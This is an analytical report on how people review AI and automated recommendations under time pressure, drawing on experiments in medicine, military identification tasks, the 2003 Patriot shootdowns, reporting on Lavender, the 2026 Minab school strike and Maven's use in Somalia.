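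The researchers designed a display to support this way of thinking. It shows an aircraft's past path and height so that officers don't have to remember them, and an arrow shows whether the aircraft is climbing or descending. Another panel lists the evidence for and against the current assessment and the assumptions behind it. An officer who thinks an aircraft is hostile can see, for example, that this depends on the assumption that it carries a weapon. The researchers chose to leave as much of the decision as possible to the officers.

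Eight expert teams tested an earlier version of the display in a simulator, each running two crowded peacekeeping scenarios with it and two without. With the display, the teams identified more of the important aircraft and ships early and midway through a scenario, though not near the end. They were also more likely to defend themselves in time against imminent threats and spent less time asking each other for basic data. The display made no difference to how often they warned an aircraft or aimed a fire-control radar at it.

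This is fairly good evidence that software can help people under time pressure without making the decision for them, though the sample was only eight teams and the people who built the display also ran the test. Officers rated the display highly for helping them avoid attacking friendly or neutral aircraft, but Morrison and colleagues don't report the number of such attacks, so we can't tell from the test whether the display would prevent another Vincennes.

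The programme also developed training for ships' teams, and its researchers reported that training and better displays each improved performance. In *Toward Development of a Tactical Decision Making Under Stress Integrated Trainer*, McCarthy, Johnston and Paris explain that smaller budgets, smaller crews and more overseas operations had pushed the Navy to do more training aboard ship.

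## How people review machine recommendations under time pressure

The Navy's TADMUS display showed officers the evidence and left them to decide what an aircraft was. Many newer systems propose an answer, which a reviewer must approve or reject before anyone acts on it. In experiments, people often accept wrong recommendations even when they could have found the error. Time pressure usually makes people rely on the machine more, but it doesn't always make them accept more of its mistakes.

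### How a check becomes a formality

Suppose software identifies 95 of every 100 targets correctly. A reviewer can approve a target in five seconds but needs three minutes to study the evidence. Studying the evidence for all 100 targets takes five hours and finds the five errors, an average of one an hour. A reviewer who approves everything unread finishes in about eight minutes and is right 95 per cent of the time.

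The second reviewer may not notice anything wrong for a while. If each recommendation has a 95 per cent chance of being correct, about 36 per cent of new reviewers would see no errors in their first 20 targets (0.95 to the power of 20) and might conclude that checking is a waste of time.

In one experiment, wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes the experiment, in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

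Giving reviewers more information helps only if they can use it with little effort. Across five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced over-reliance on AI only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task alone, according to *AI Watchdog* (2026). Screen layout matters for the same reason. In *The Triage Trap* (2026), Eli Talbert, an Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports US Special Operations Command, warns that if approving a target takes one click and questioning it takes five, people will approve by default.

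Refusing a target can also be socially awkward. Reviewers seldom have to explain an approval, but if they refuse, they may have to justify the delay to people who are waiting, perhaps impatiently, for targets. A former senior military official told Washington Technology that about two weeks into a conflict, commanders are working through their prepared target list and start asking how fast the staff can generate more.

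"I can't tell" is often the most accurate answer a reviewer could give. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports online experiments in which people could decline to answer any question. Those who could consult an AI declined less often, even when its advice was wrong and the researchers rewarded accuracy.

Seeing the machine's answer can also shift a reviewer's estimate. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, the experts estimated again while seeing an AI's estimate. The AI's estimate influenced their final answers nearly as much as their own earlier estimates did.

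The AI improved the experts' accuracy overall, but in about 7 per cent of the AI-assisted estimates, an expert who had been right the first time followed the AI to a wrong answer. Averaging two independent estimates is usually sensible, but here it could turn a right answer into a wrong one, because an estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 per cent, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. For example, if an expert correctly estimated 20 per cent and the AI estimated 40, giving them equal weight would produce a wrong answer of 30.

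### Aircraft identification at West Point

In 2022 Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn used a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries to test automation bias in a military task. People who knew the least about AI were slightly averse to its advice, people who knew a little tended to trust it too much, and the best informed were better calibrated. Few people were well informed, with only 25 of the 9,000 answering two factual questions about AI correctly.

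The participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then usually received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was equally likely to be right or wrong.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 earlier participants who had attended university and were 25 or younger. Their main analysis covers the easier rounds, in which people could see every feature they needed.

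The cadets followed bad advice less often than the public did. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials, against 9.0 per cent for the public. In about half of all trials the advice was good and could not mislead anyone. When the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of switching to the AI's answer, adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and knowledge of AI, was 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when they had read that the adviser was extensively tested, but reading this made almost no difference to the public.

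Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain the difference, though they say they cannot prove it. Skill at the task may also explain it. The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right and the public got 52 per cent, about what guessing would achieve. Adjusting for a score from five practice rounds may not fully remove the gap in skill. The two groups also took the test three years apart, and the cadets all came from a US military academy.

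Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which they call algorithm aversion. They count everyone who did not switch after correct advice, and this seems to include people who had already given the right answer, so the figure probably overstates distrust of the machine.

They also cite the USS Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion, writing that Aegis had correctly identified the airliner as civilian. But the ship's equipment had also picked up a misleading military code, so the crew did not simply reject a correct answer.

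The West Point result is encouraging, but people have plenty of reason to stay alert when an adviser is wrong half the time. A real targeting system would be harder to supervise in this respect. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varies.

### Reviews against the clock

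The comparison at West Point was between two groups of people, not between two amounts of time. Other researchers have varied the time available.

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023), people prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by following a set of rules. An AI gave them the best answer 60 per cent of the time, a second-best answer 20 per cent of the time, and a wrong answer the other 20 per cent. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) asked people whether two photographs showed the same person, and truthfully told them that the facial recognition aid was right 92.3 per cent of the time. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used trick questions and a chatbot. Rosbach's team gave pathologists a time limit on half of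 their images.

| Experiment | Participants | Time pressure | Effect on accepting bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaroop and colleagues, second experiment | 316 online participants | A timer recommending 60 seconds, against no timer | Rose from 41% to 59% when the advice came first |
| Hua and colleagues | 129 online participants | Photographs visible for 2 seconds, against 5 or 10 | No significant rise |
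| Rosbach and colleagues | 28 pathology experts | A time limit, against none | No more frequent, but the resulting errors were larger |
| Shaw and Nave, second study | 485 people, in a laboratory and online | 30 seconds per question, against no limit | 72% with the limit and 75% without, no reliable difference |

The percentages measure different things, so only comparisons within each row are meaningful. Swaroop's figures, for example, include every case in which someone gave the same answer as a mistaken AI, even if they would have made that mistake anyway.

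Even in the row with the clearest harm, AI saved time and protected average accuracy. Without AI, the average score on the alien puzzles fell from 66 to 51 per cent when a timer was running. With the AI's advice shown first, it fell only from 77 to 74 per cent, and people took 41 seconds per puzzle instead of 76. But people also accepted more of the AI's mistakes, which a commander who saw only the average score would miss.

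Swaroop and colleagues also had some people answer before they saw the advice. Under time pressure, they repeated the AI's mistakes 44 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for people who saw the advice first. Those who answered first took 14 seconds longer per puzzle and were about as accurate overall.

In an earlier experiment, 159 people worked in alternating five-minute blocks with and without a timer. Over-reliance rose from 51 to 56 per cent with the timer, but the increase was not statistically significant. One reason may be that people kept working fast after the timer disappeared. If target reviewers behave similarly, giving them more time after a busy week may not restore careful checking.

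The face-matching result offers limited reassurance because the aid made only two mistakes at each viewing time, which gave the researchers little chance to detect a difference. After people saw the aid's answer, their accuracy on those cases fell by 44 per cent in the two-second condition and by 31 per cent in the ten-second condition. The researchers had predicted a larger fall with less viewing time, but the difference could be due to chance.

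The aid raised participants' accuracy in the same experiment from 65 to 79 per cent, and helped most when they had seen the photographs for only two seconds. But the aid alone would have scored 92.3 per cent. Participants often failed to correct its mistakes and also overruled it when it was right. Adding a human reviewer therefore does not necessarily make a system more accurate, especially if the reviewer is a novice at a task the machine does well.

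*Offloading Score* (2026), a paper on measuring reliance on AI, calls the evidence that time pressure increases reliance on tools "robust", while Rosbach and colleagues call the findings mixed. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as reliance. People who barely saw two photographs have good reason to follow an aid that is usually right. They rely on the aid more, but do not necessarily accept more bad advice that they could have caught by thinking carefully.

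The effect of time pressure also depends on which part of the process is shortened. Swaroop and colleagues describe a study by Cao and colleagues in which people who had less time to reconsider after seeing the advice usually relied on it less. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), on emergency medicine, cites a study in which people given more time were more likely to abandon their first decision and accept the AI's. Because changing one's mind takes time, a rushed reviewer who has already formed a view may stick to it, while one who hasn't may adopt the machine's.

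In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues found that people managing simulated uncrewed vehicles decided faster and more accurately when they received recommendations. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that, in a similar setting, showing more of the system's reasoning helped people judge when to follow it and made their correct decisions faster. But *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* reports an experiment in which screeners got 88.3 per cent of cases right without an aid and 86.3 per cent with one. Time pressure reduced accuracy more, from 90.4 to 83.7 per cent, mostly because people missed more of the forbidden items.

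### "Cognitive surrender"

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, of the Wharton business school, use the term "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of working one out. They tested for it by giving 1,372 people questions that have a tempting wrong answer. A classic example of such a question asks how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say ten cents, but the correct answer is five.

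Some participants could ask a chatbot for help. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the correct answer to some questions and a tempting wrong answer to others. In the first study, with 359 people, those without a chatbot got 46 per cent of the questions right. Those with one got 71 per cent right when its answers were correct and 32 per cent when they were wrong. Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65 to 77 per cent, although the chatbot was wrong about half the time.

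When people consulted the faulty chatbot, they followed its answer 80 per cent of the time. That figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answer was the one that people tend to reach by themselves. Without any AI, participants were wrong 54 per cent of the time. Access to a faulty chatbot raised that to about 68 per cent, so the bad advice added errors but did not cause most of them.

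Washington Technology overstates this research in saying that users rely on the AI even when they know it is wrong, because nobody told the participants which answers were faulty. The experiments took place in single sessions, so they can't show whether people check less and less over months of use.

The 30-second limit made people less likely to find the right answer after rejecting a faulty chatbot's advice, an effect that the follow rates in the table don't show. Shaw and Nave pooled the cases from all three studies in which people had consulted a faulty chatbot. Ordinarily, about 18 per cent rejected its answer and found the right one. Under the time limit only 6 per cent did, while the share who rejected its answer but gave another wrong one rose from about 6 to 14 per cent. People under the limit still rejected bad advice fairly often, but they had less time to work out the right answer.

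A target reviewer may only need to suspect a mistake to stop a strike. Someone answering a puzzle has to supply a number, but a reviewer can refuse a strike without knowing what the building really is. This only helps if a refusal means nobody attacks. If the case goes back to an analyst who must quickly propose something else, the analyst may make another mistake.

In Shaw and Nave's third study, with 450 people, one group received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. This group rejected faulty advice 42 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the others. They also followed accurate advice slightly more often, so they had not just become more suspicious of all advice. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Target analysts seldom get feedback that quickly, if at all.

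Experience and responsibility may also help. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested specialists on tasks that resembled their own work, whereas many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the answer. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people with more at stake spent longer on AI-supported diagnoses. But expertise alone is not a reliable safeguard, since even the most experienced of the radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

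### Options that never reach the reviewer

These experiments all tested how people judge what they are shown, but Talbert is concerned about what software removes before anyone looks, and calls the result the "triage trap". A commander with automation bias sees several possible targets and gives too much weight to the one the machine recommends, whereas a commander in the triage trap is shown only one target and can only approve or reject it.

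Suppose software examines 1,000 objects, 60 of which are missile launchers, and shows a reviewer the 50 it ranks highest. Of these, 45 are launchers. A perfect reviewer would reject the other five, but 15 launchers would remain among the 950 objects that nobody looked at. An audit of the reviewer's decisions would find no errors. To discover the missed launchers, someone would have to check a sample of those 950 objects, and a random sample of 100 would contain only one or two launchers on average.

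The same filtering can hide doubts about the targets that reviewers do see. If software rates a vehicle as 55 per cent likely to be a launcher and 45 per cent likely to be a water tanker, but displays only "launcher", the reviewer has little reason to look for a water tank. Talbert therefore wants doctrine to require systems to show competing explanations in some cases, even if this takes longer.

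Talbert describes a training exercise in which an AI monitored a hotel's cameras. A role-player left by a side exit with his head down, wearing a simple disguise. The software gave that camera a low priority and showed other feeds instead. When another sensor suggested that he had left, an analyst rewound the recording and recognised his uneven walk. The analyst could correct the error because the footage still existed and a separate source had given a reason to check it.

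The distinction between the two failures is useful but not as sharp as Talbert makes it. Rosbach and colleagues, like many psychologists, use "automation bias" for both following a wrong recommendation and missing a problem because the system did not flag it. The second error overlaps with Talbert's triage trap. The practical difference is whether the reviewer could still see the evidence the system did not flag. If so, better training or more time might help, but neither will help a reviewer who has no way to reach it. Kahn and colleagues tested only whether cadets followed wrong recommendations, so the cadets' good results do not show how they would cope with missing options.

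Human staffs also filter what a commander sees, for example by presenting a favoured plan "with two throwaways", as Brender describes. A commander can ask the planners what they left out, but a user can recover what software left out only if the system keeps it and makes it searchable. Talbert does not measure how often the trap occurs, and no headquarters could show a commander everything. But given his argument, a record of careful human approvals is not enough to show that a targeting process works.

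### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. On 2 April, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, after the system indicated an incoming missile. The Patriot's software used fixed rules rather than learning from data, but its crews had much the same job as people who review AI recommendations today.

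Talbert writes that the crews trusted automated classifications over human observations that contradicted them. According to the British board of inquiry into the loss of the Tornado, the crew in that case had less information. The software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the Tornado did not respond to the battery's electronic request for identification. The crew had about a minute to decide and lacked a full picture of the airspace because some of their communications equipment was still in transit.

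Waiting might have saved the aircraft, because the board thought the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if the threat had been a real anti-radiation missile, waiting could have killed the crew. The board also criticised the classification rules, which covered missiles from around the world and not just those Iraq was likely to have. The crew's training had focused on recognising threats in general and had not prepared them to spot false alarms.

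The Pentagon's Defense Science Board, an advisory panel, reported in 2005 that Patriot operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This made sense for the heavy missile attacks Patriot was designed for, but in 2003 Iraq fired few ballistic missiles while the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties.

A system can be very accurate and still raise many false alarms when friendly aircraft far outnumber enemy missiles. Suppose a battery tracks 10,000 friendly aircraft and 10 enemy missiles. Its software correctly identifies every missile and mislabels only one aircraft in 1,000. It will report 20 missiles, and 10 of them will be friendly aircraft. An operator who knows that the software is 99.9 per cent accurate may see no reason to hesitate, although half of its warnings are wrong.

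The Army had taught the crews to trust the system, and the crew that fired on the Tornado had little evidence to contradict it, so their trust was not only a personal bias. Telling that crew to be more sceptical would not have restored its communications or repaired the aircraft's identification signal.

### Lavender and the 20-second review

The best-known claim about hurried reviews of AI-generated targets concerns Lavender, the Israeli system that marked people in Gaza as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers in +972 Magazine and Local Call. They said that early in the war the army let officers treat Lavender's output almost as an order. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target and handling dozens a day.

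According to these officers, the main check was whether the target was a man, since the armed groups had no women in those roles. They also said the army had examined a sample of several hundred names and found Lavender right about 90 per cent of the time. Checking the target's sex would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a male police officer, a militant's male relative or a man with the same name as a militant. If one name in ten was wrong, most of the mistakes would probably have passed this check.

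The Israeli military rejected this account. It told the Guardian that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people forces could attack. It said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that the target meets the conditions set by international law and Israeli directives.

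Kahn and colleagues also doubt the reports that operators had only seconds to decide. In a footnote citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, they write that this claim was probably incorrect. In their view, Lavender's use reflected the levels of confidence Israeli commanders were willing to accept. Talbert calls the reporting politically contested and says his argument does not depend on it.

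These accounts could each be partly true, because the military's reply describes what the rules require, while the officers described what they say happened. An analyst might also have examined a name at one stage before another officer gave it 20 seconds at a later one. The reported 20-second checks are consistent with the level of confidence commanders accepted, because a commander who tolerates one error in ten has little reason to demand a longer check.

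Lack of time does not fully explain such short reviews. At 20 seconds each, 50 targets take less than 17 minutes. The officers may have had many other duties, but reviewing each target for five minutes would have taken a little over four hours of one person's day. If the officers' account is accurate, the short checks mainly reflected a decision about how much certainty to require before killing someone. Training individual reviewers to resist automation bias would not change that decision. Time-stamped approval records could show how long the reviews took, but Israel has not published them.

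## What wartime records show: Minab and Somalia

The United States has not published its investigation of the missile strike that hit a primary school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026. But officials have told journalists a good deal about the strike, which is now the best-documented case involving fast targeting, a reduced staff and AI decision support together. A second wartime record, less detailed but covering many strikes, is a count of US strikes and civilian deaths in Somalia before and after American forces there received early Maven software.

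### The school and its database entry

The missiles struck during morning lessons on the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that monitors civilian harm, counts at least 157 people killed, most of them children, and at least 95 wounded. Amnesty International (2026) reported 168 deaths, and Iranian state media reported 182. Accounts also differ on whether two or three missiles hit the site.

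Amnesty International found that the attack directly struck the school, along with 12 structures in a neighboring compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's military. A stray missile is therefore an unlikely explanation. The planners had probably listed the school as part of that compound.

The building had once belonged to the base. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, the Iranians separated the two between 2013 and 2016 by putting up a fence, removing watchtowers and opening three public entrances. The school gained blue and pink walls and a sports field painted on the asphalt, and it had been visible online for years. The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies target data to the commands, still coded the building as part of a military installation in 2026.

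One analyst had noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a digital tool with no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report. That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late. Reviewers looked at the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry. In a July letter to Hegseth, Senator Kaine (2026) wrote that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target".

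If every reviewer relied on the same old record, those approvals added little evidence, like the repeated reports of a descent on the Vincennes.

### More than 1,000 targets in a day

The fullest account of the days before the strike is a September 2026 Bloomberg investigation, sourced to officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises it in a newsletter that openly campaigns against the Trump administration. The headline overstates the findings, in which AI is one contributing cause alongside flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts.

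By this account, the military received an order for an extensive assault in late February, then struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Staff prepare attacks on fixed sites beforehand, so this average does not measure how long they had to review each target. The more relevant change is that building and vetting the proposed target lists took minutes with Maven, when it used to take hours. Erfan does not report how many minutes staff spent on each target, or how many people did the work.

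Maven had supported a much smaller flow of targets in Ukraine. On its busiest day in 2022, the XVIII Airborne Corps passed 267 possible targets to the Ukrainians. This figure comes from *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of journalist Katrina Manson's book about Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that produced the system. The comparison is loose because these were locations offered to an ally, not targets that Americans struck.

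The Iran campaign stayed large. The Decoder cites a Wall Street Journal figure of more than 3,000 targets hit in the first days, and in a March video Cooper put the total above 5,500. In Foreign Policy in Focus, Hudson gives a figure of 13,500 US strikes and says that Maven supported almost all of them. A single target can take several strikes, so Hudson's figure is not directly comparable with the other two.

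Commanders had warnings that some of the intelligence was old. Three sources told CNN that senior officials received messages saying it "needed to be re-vetted" (Reed, 2026, *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre*). Two of the sources said commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school (Zachary Cohen, CNN, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*).

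The military had a procedure for such doubts called target vetting, an optional check on whether a site is what analysts think it is. Vetting would have sent the question back to intelligence specialists. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it requested vetting. Just Security cites reports that Central Command officers created the coordinates from the DIA's data without comparing the data with current images.

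Two other possible safeguards also failed. No civilian-protection official reviewed the site, because the 2025 cuts had left Central Command with only one such specialist. Some of the command's staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not.

That expectation is the closest reported match to CSET's warning about "a false perception of AI capabilities". Maven apparently had no check for old data at the time of the strike, since Palantir added one afterward. Erfan does not say how many people had this expectation, or whether any of them handled the Minab target.

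### The unpublished investigation

Within a week, according to Cohen, military analysts had completed the first two stages of the damage assessment, which pointed to an American strike. President Trump at first suggested that Iran was to blame. *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* (Lowell) traces this claim to an early intelligence assessment that the agencies abandoned almost at once. By 12 March the Pentagon had opened a formal investigation, after a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault (Michigan Public, 2026).

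A general from outside Central Command led the investigation and submitted a report in April, according to members of Congress. Central Command had still not released the report in July, when AP (2026) noted that more than 120 days had passed without a final accounting. Trump told Fox News that month, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report." The inquiry was still unpublished in late October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

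CNN's sources also said nobody had ordered the third stage of the damage assessment, in which DIA analysts review all the relevant images and other intelligence. They called this omission unprecedented for a noteworthy strike. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that stage, and that Central Command needed more time because the failures went back years and involved many layers.

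The official's explanation is plausible, since a mistake that began before 2019 would take time to trace. But because of the secrecy, only a handful of officers could read what the people involved had told investigators, so commanders still ordering strikes on Iran could not use it to avoid a similar mistake.

Cooper has publicly treated Minab as a separate case. After the New York Times documented damage to 22 Iranian schools and 17 healthcare institutions, he denied American involvement in all but one, saying that "the other 38 did not have a US munition nexus at all" (quoted in a separate entry by Airwars, 2026). The remaining case is the Minab school, so his wording implies that an American weapon hit it, but he did not say so in that statement. According to Airwars, as of June the military had officially said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a Revolutionary Guard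 base.

Most of the public evidence about causes therefore comes from unnamed officials, some of whom may want to protect themselves or their agencies. The claim about the outdated entry has the most support, because satellite images show the school's history and several news organisations reported the same preliminary finding. Fewer sources support the claims about bypassed warnings and reliance on Maven, and the full report could strengthen or weaken them.

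### People, software or the institution

Less than three weeks after the strike, Albergotti (2026), reporting for the news outlet Semafor, argued in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that critics had rushed to blame the software. Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign told him that the compound would have been a deliberate target, chosen in advance from a list the United States had built over decades. Military lawyers scrutinise that list, and human reviewers would have looked at the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike.

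On this account, software could have helped prevent the mistake. A reviewer who noticed something odd would normally have asked for a computer vision check, which compares old and new satellite images pixel by pixel. Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone had asked for one. Albergotti thinks AI probably would not have made this mistake, since even an internet search could have revealed the school. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

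Albergotti's sources mostly described normal practice, which may not have been followed in a hurried campaign. He also writes that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target. CNN reported the bypassed warnings nearly four months later. Both accounts can be true only if the warnings reached senior officials but not the reviewers, or if the reviewers also disregarded them.

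Palantir likewise denies that its software was at fault, telling Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". The company has an obvious interest in saying this, but nobody has publicly shown that Maven malfunctioned. A system can work as its maker intended and still contribute to an error if its users expect it to do more.

Reports conflict on how the school got onto the strike list. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude, Anthropic's language model, working within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, whereas Albergotti says Claude's task was to scan and summarise documents. Neither links Claude specifically to the school. Maven could have recommended a site that was already on the old list, in which case Bloomberg and Semafor's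 sources would have been describing two stages of the same process.

Just Security argues that if Maven took in the DIA's old label without checking its age, the software may have given an existing error "a false aura of analytical confidence". This is compatible with officials' statements that an AI system was unlikely to be the source of the mistake. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believes a person made the final decision. He is probably right, but almost every account of the strike assumes human approval, so his view does little to settle what went wrong.

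Crootof (2026), a law professor, argues in the Lawfare article *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* that the Pentagon used a deeply flawed process for selecting targets, and that whether it included AI is secondary. American forces killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015 and ten civilians in another mistaken strike there in 2021. Experts who studied more than 2,000 incidents attributed half of the civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan to misidentification. But Crootof thinks AI can make such errors faster and more numerous.

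Her argument accounts for more of the reported facts than the other explanations. The military chose to make vetting optional, left its databases unconnected and reduced the staff who might have objected. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, made a related criticism to the Los Angeles Times. He said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, and that targeting had declined as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism. By 2017, he could barely find people to fill the jobs.

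Nearly any failure fits an institutional explanation, so it does not help a commander decide whether to spend the next dollar on a database, more analysts or a slower schedule. Identifying which of the causes the strike depended on helps with that decision.

### Would more time have helped?

The strike almost certainly would not have happened without the false database entry. Military experts told Semafor that the building would have come off the target list if the entry had identified it as a school. The strike also would not have happened if someone had checked the entry against a current source and acted on what they found, since a recent satellite image would have shown the playground.

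More time with the same entry would not have exposed the mistake. Reviewers validated the building repeatedly in the nearly seven years between the analyst's note and the strike, and for much of that time they were presumably not preparing an imminent attack. Just Security points out that a military lawyer would not have found the error either if the legal review relied on the DIA's classification. A careful estimate of civilian harm could also have been far too low, because it would have assumed that the building was military.

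Extra time would have helped if staff had used it to get new evidence. If comparing a target's entry with a current image takes 15 minutes, checking 1,000 targets would take 250 hours, which 21 people could do in one 12-hour shift. If only 200 entries carried warnings about their age, five people could check those in a shift. The real numbers are not public, and some checks would take much longer. But the calculation suggests that a basic check was feasible even in the last two days, if the command had trained people available and told them to do it.

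The pace probably mattered mainly because it gave commanders a reason to skip a check. In the experiments on time pressure, by contrast, people looked at the evidence too briefly. At Minab, if CNN's sources are right, the system warned that the data was old, and senior officials decided to go ahead anyway. They might have done the same with another week to prepare, but two of the sources attributed the decision to a rush for targets.

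American and Israeli leaders also chose when to start the war, so this deadline came from the order for an assault in late February, not from an enemy attack. The staff who received the order could not change it, but their superiors could have delayed the assault or postponed strikes on the targets with old intelligence.

The risk that boats and crews would leave once the war began was an argument for hitting the naval base early, but not for leaving the entry unchecked in the years before or for attacking every building on the block. Just Security argues that the legal duty to do everything feasible to verify a target is hard to reconcile with relying on years-old data about a fixed site when public images showed its civilian use. Feasibility depends partly on the time available, so a commander in a sudden emergency would have a better excuse.

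The effect of the missing civilian-protection staff is harder to assess. They might have consulted local sources or a map of schools to check the DIA's data independently. But one specialist could not have examined 1,000 targets. Even the ten people that The Intercept says the command once had would have faced 100 targets each, or 25 hours of work at 15 minutes per target. A full team would have had a reasonable chance of finding the school, especially if it started with buildings near homes, but could still have missed it.

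No published evidence shows that the strike required AI. In 1999, before Maven existed, American forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because they relied on an outdated map. Software may have made the Minab strike more likely by helping the command prepare so many targets at once, but only if a shorter list would have left the compound out. A military base already on file could easily have been on a shorter list too. The better-supported link is the reported belief that Maven would catch old data. If staff held that belief about the Minab entry, they may have skipped a check they would otherwise have made.

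Minab is therefore strong evidence that a faster process can let an old error lead to an attack, and weaker evidence that AI caused the attack. Faster software could also have helped. A program that compared every entry with recent images and public maps might have found the school in seconds, although someone would still have had to act on the alert.

### Somalia before and after Maven

One strike cannot show whether AI makes such errors more common. In *Maven's dawn*, an Airwars investigation published jointly with The Intercept, Shabibi (2026) looked for a pattern in an earlier campaign. According to Manson, Maven's algorithms arrived in December 2017 at Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia used by US special forces. The algorithms searched drone video for people, vehicles and other objects. The Maven Smart System that commanders used against Iran came later and does much more.

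Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the investigation's figures. The deaths per strike in the table are calculated from them.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times as many |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times as many |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | Up 32% |
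| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | Up by at least 40% |

The increase in strikes accounts for most of the additional deaths. If the rate had stayed at 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. That is 35 more than in the first period, and the higher rate accounts for the other 19. A headquarters that strikes more often can therefore kill many more civilians even if it takes as much care with each strike as before, which is a reason to track total deaths as well as deaths per strike.

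The increase in the rate is less certain because the numbers are small. Ten more deaths in the first period, which a single strike could cause, would have raised its rate to 0.55, above the second period's. Only about nine of the first 64 strikes reportedly harmed civilians, so the rise from one in seven to a little over one in five could easily be chance.

A larger problem is that the rules for strikes changed in the same year. Before 2017, US forces in Somalia needed near certainty that the target was present and that the strike would not harm civilians. The Trump administration then designated part of the country an "area of active hostilities", loosened these requirements and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. CounterVortex's *US air-strikes target Shabaab ‘encampment’* (2018) dates the change to March 2017, about nine months before Maven arrived.

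Each part of this change could raise the figures even without software. A lower standard of certainty allows more strikes, including ones that carry more risk to civilians. Approval at a lower level can make decisions faster. The Intercept reported that the military also used more private contractors in the same period, which further complicates the comparison.

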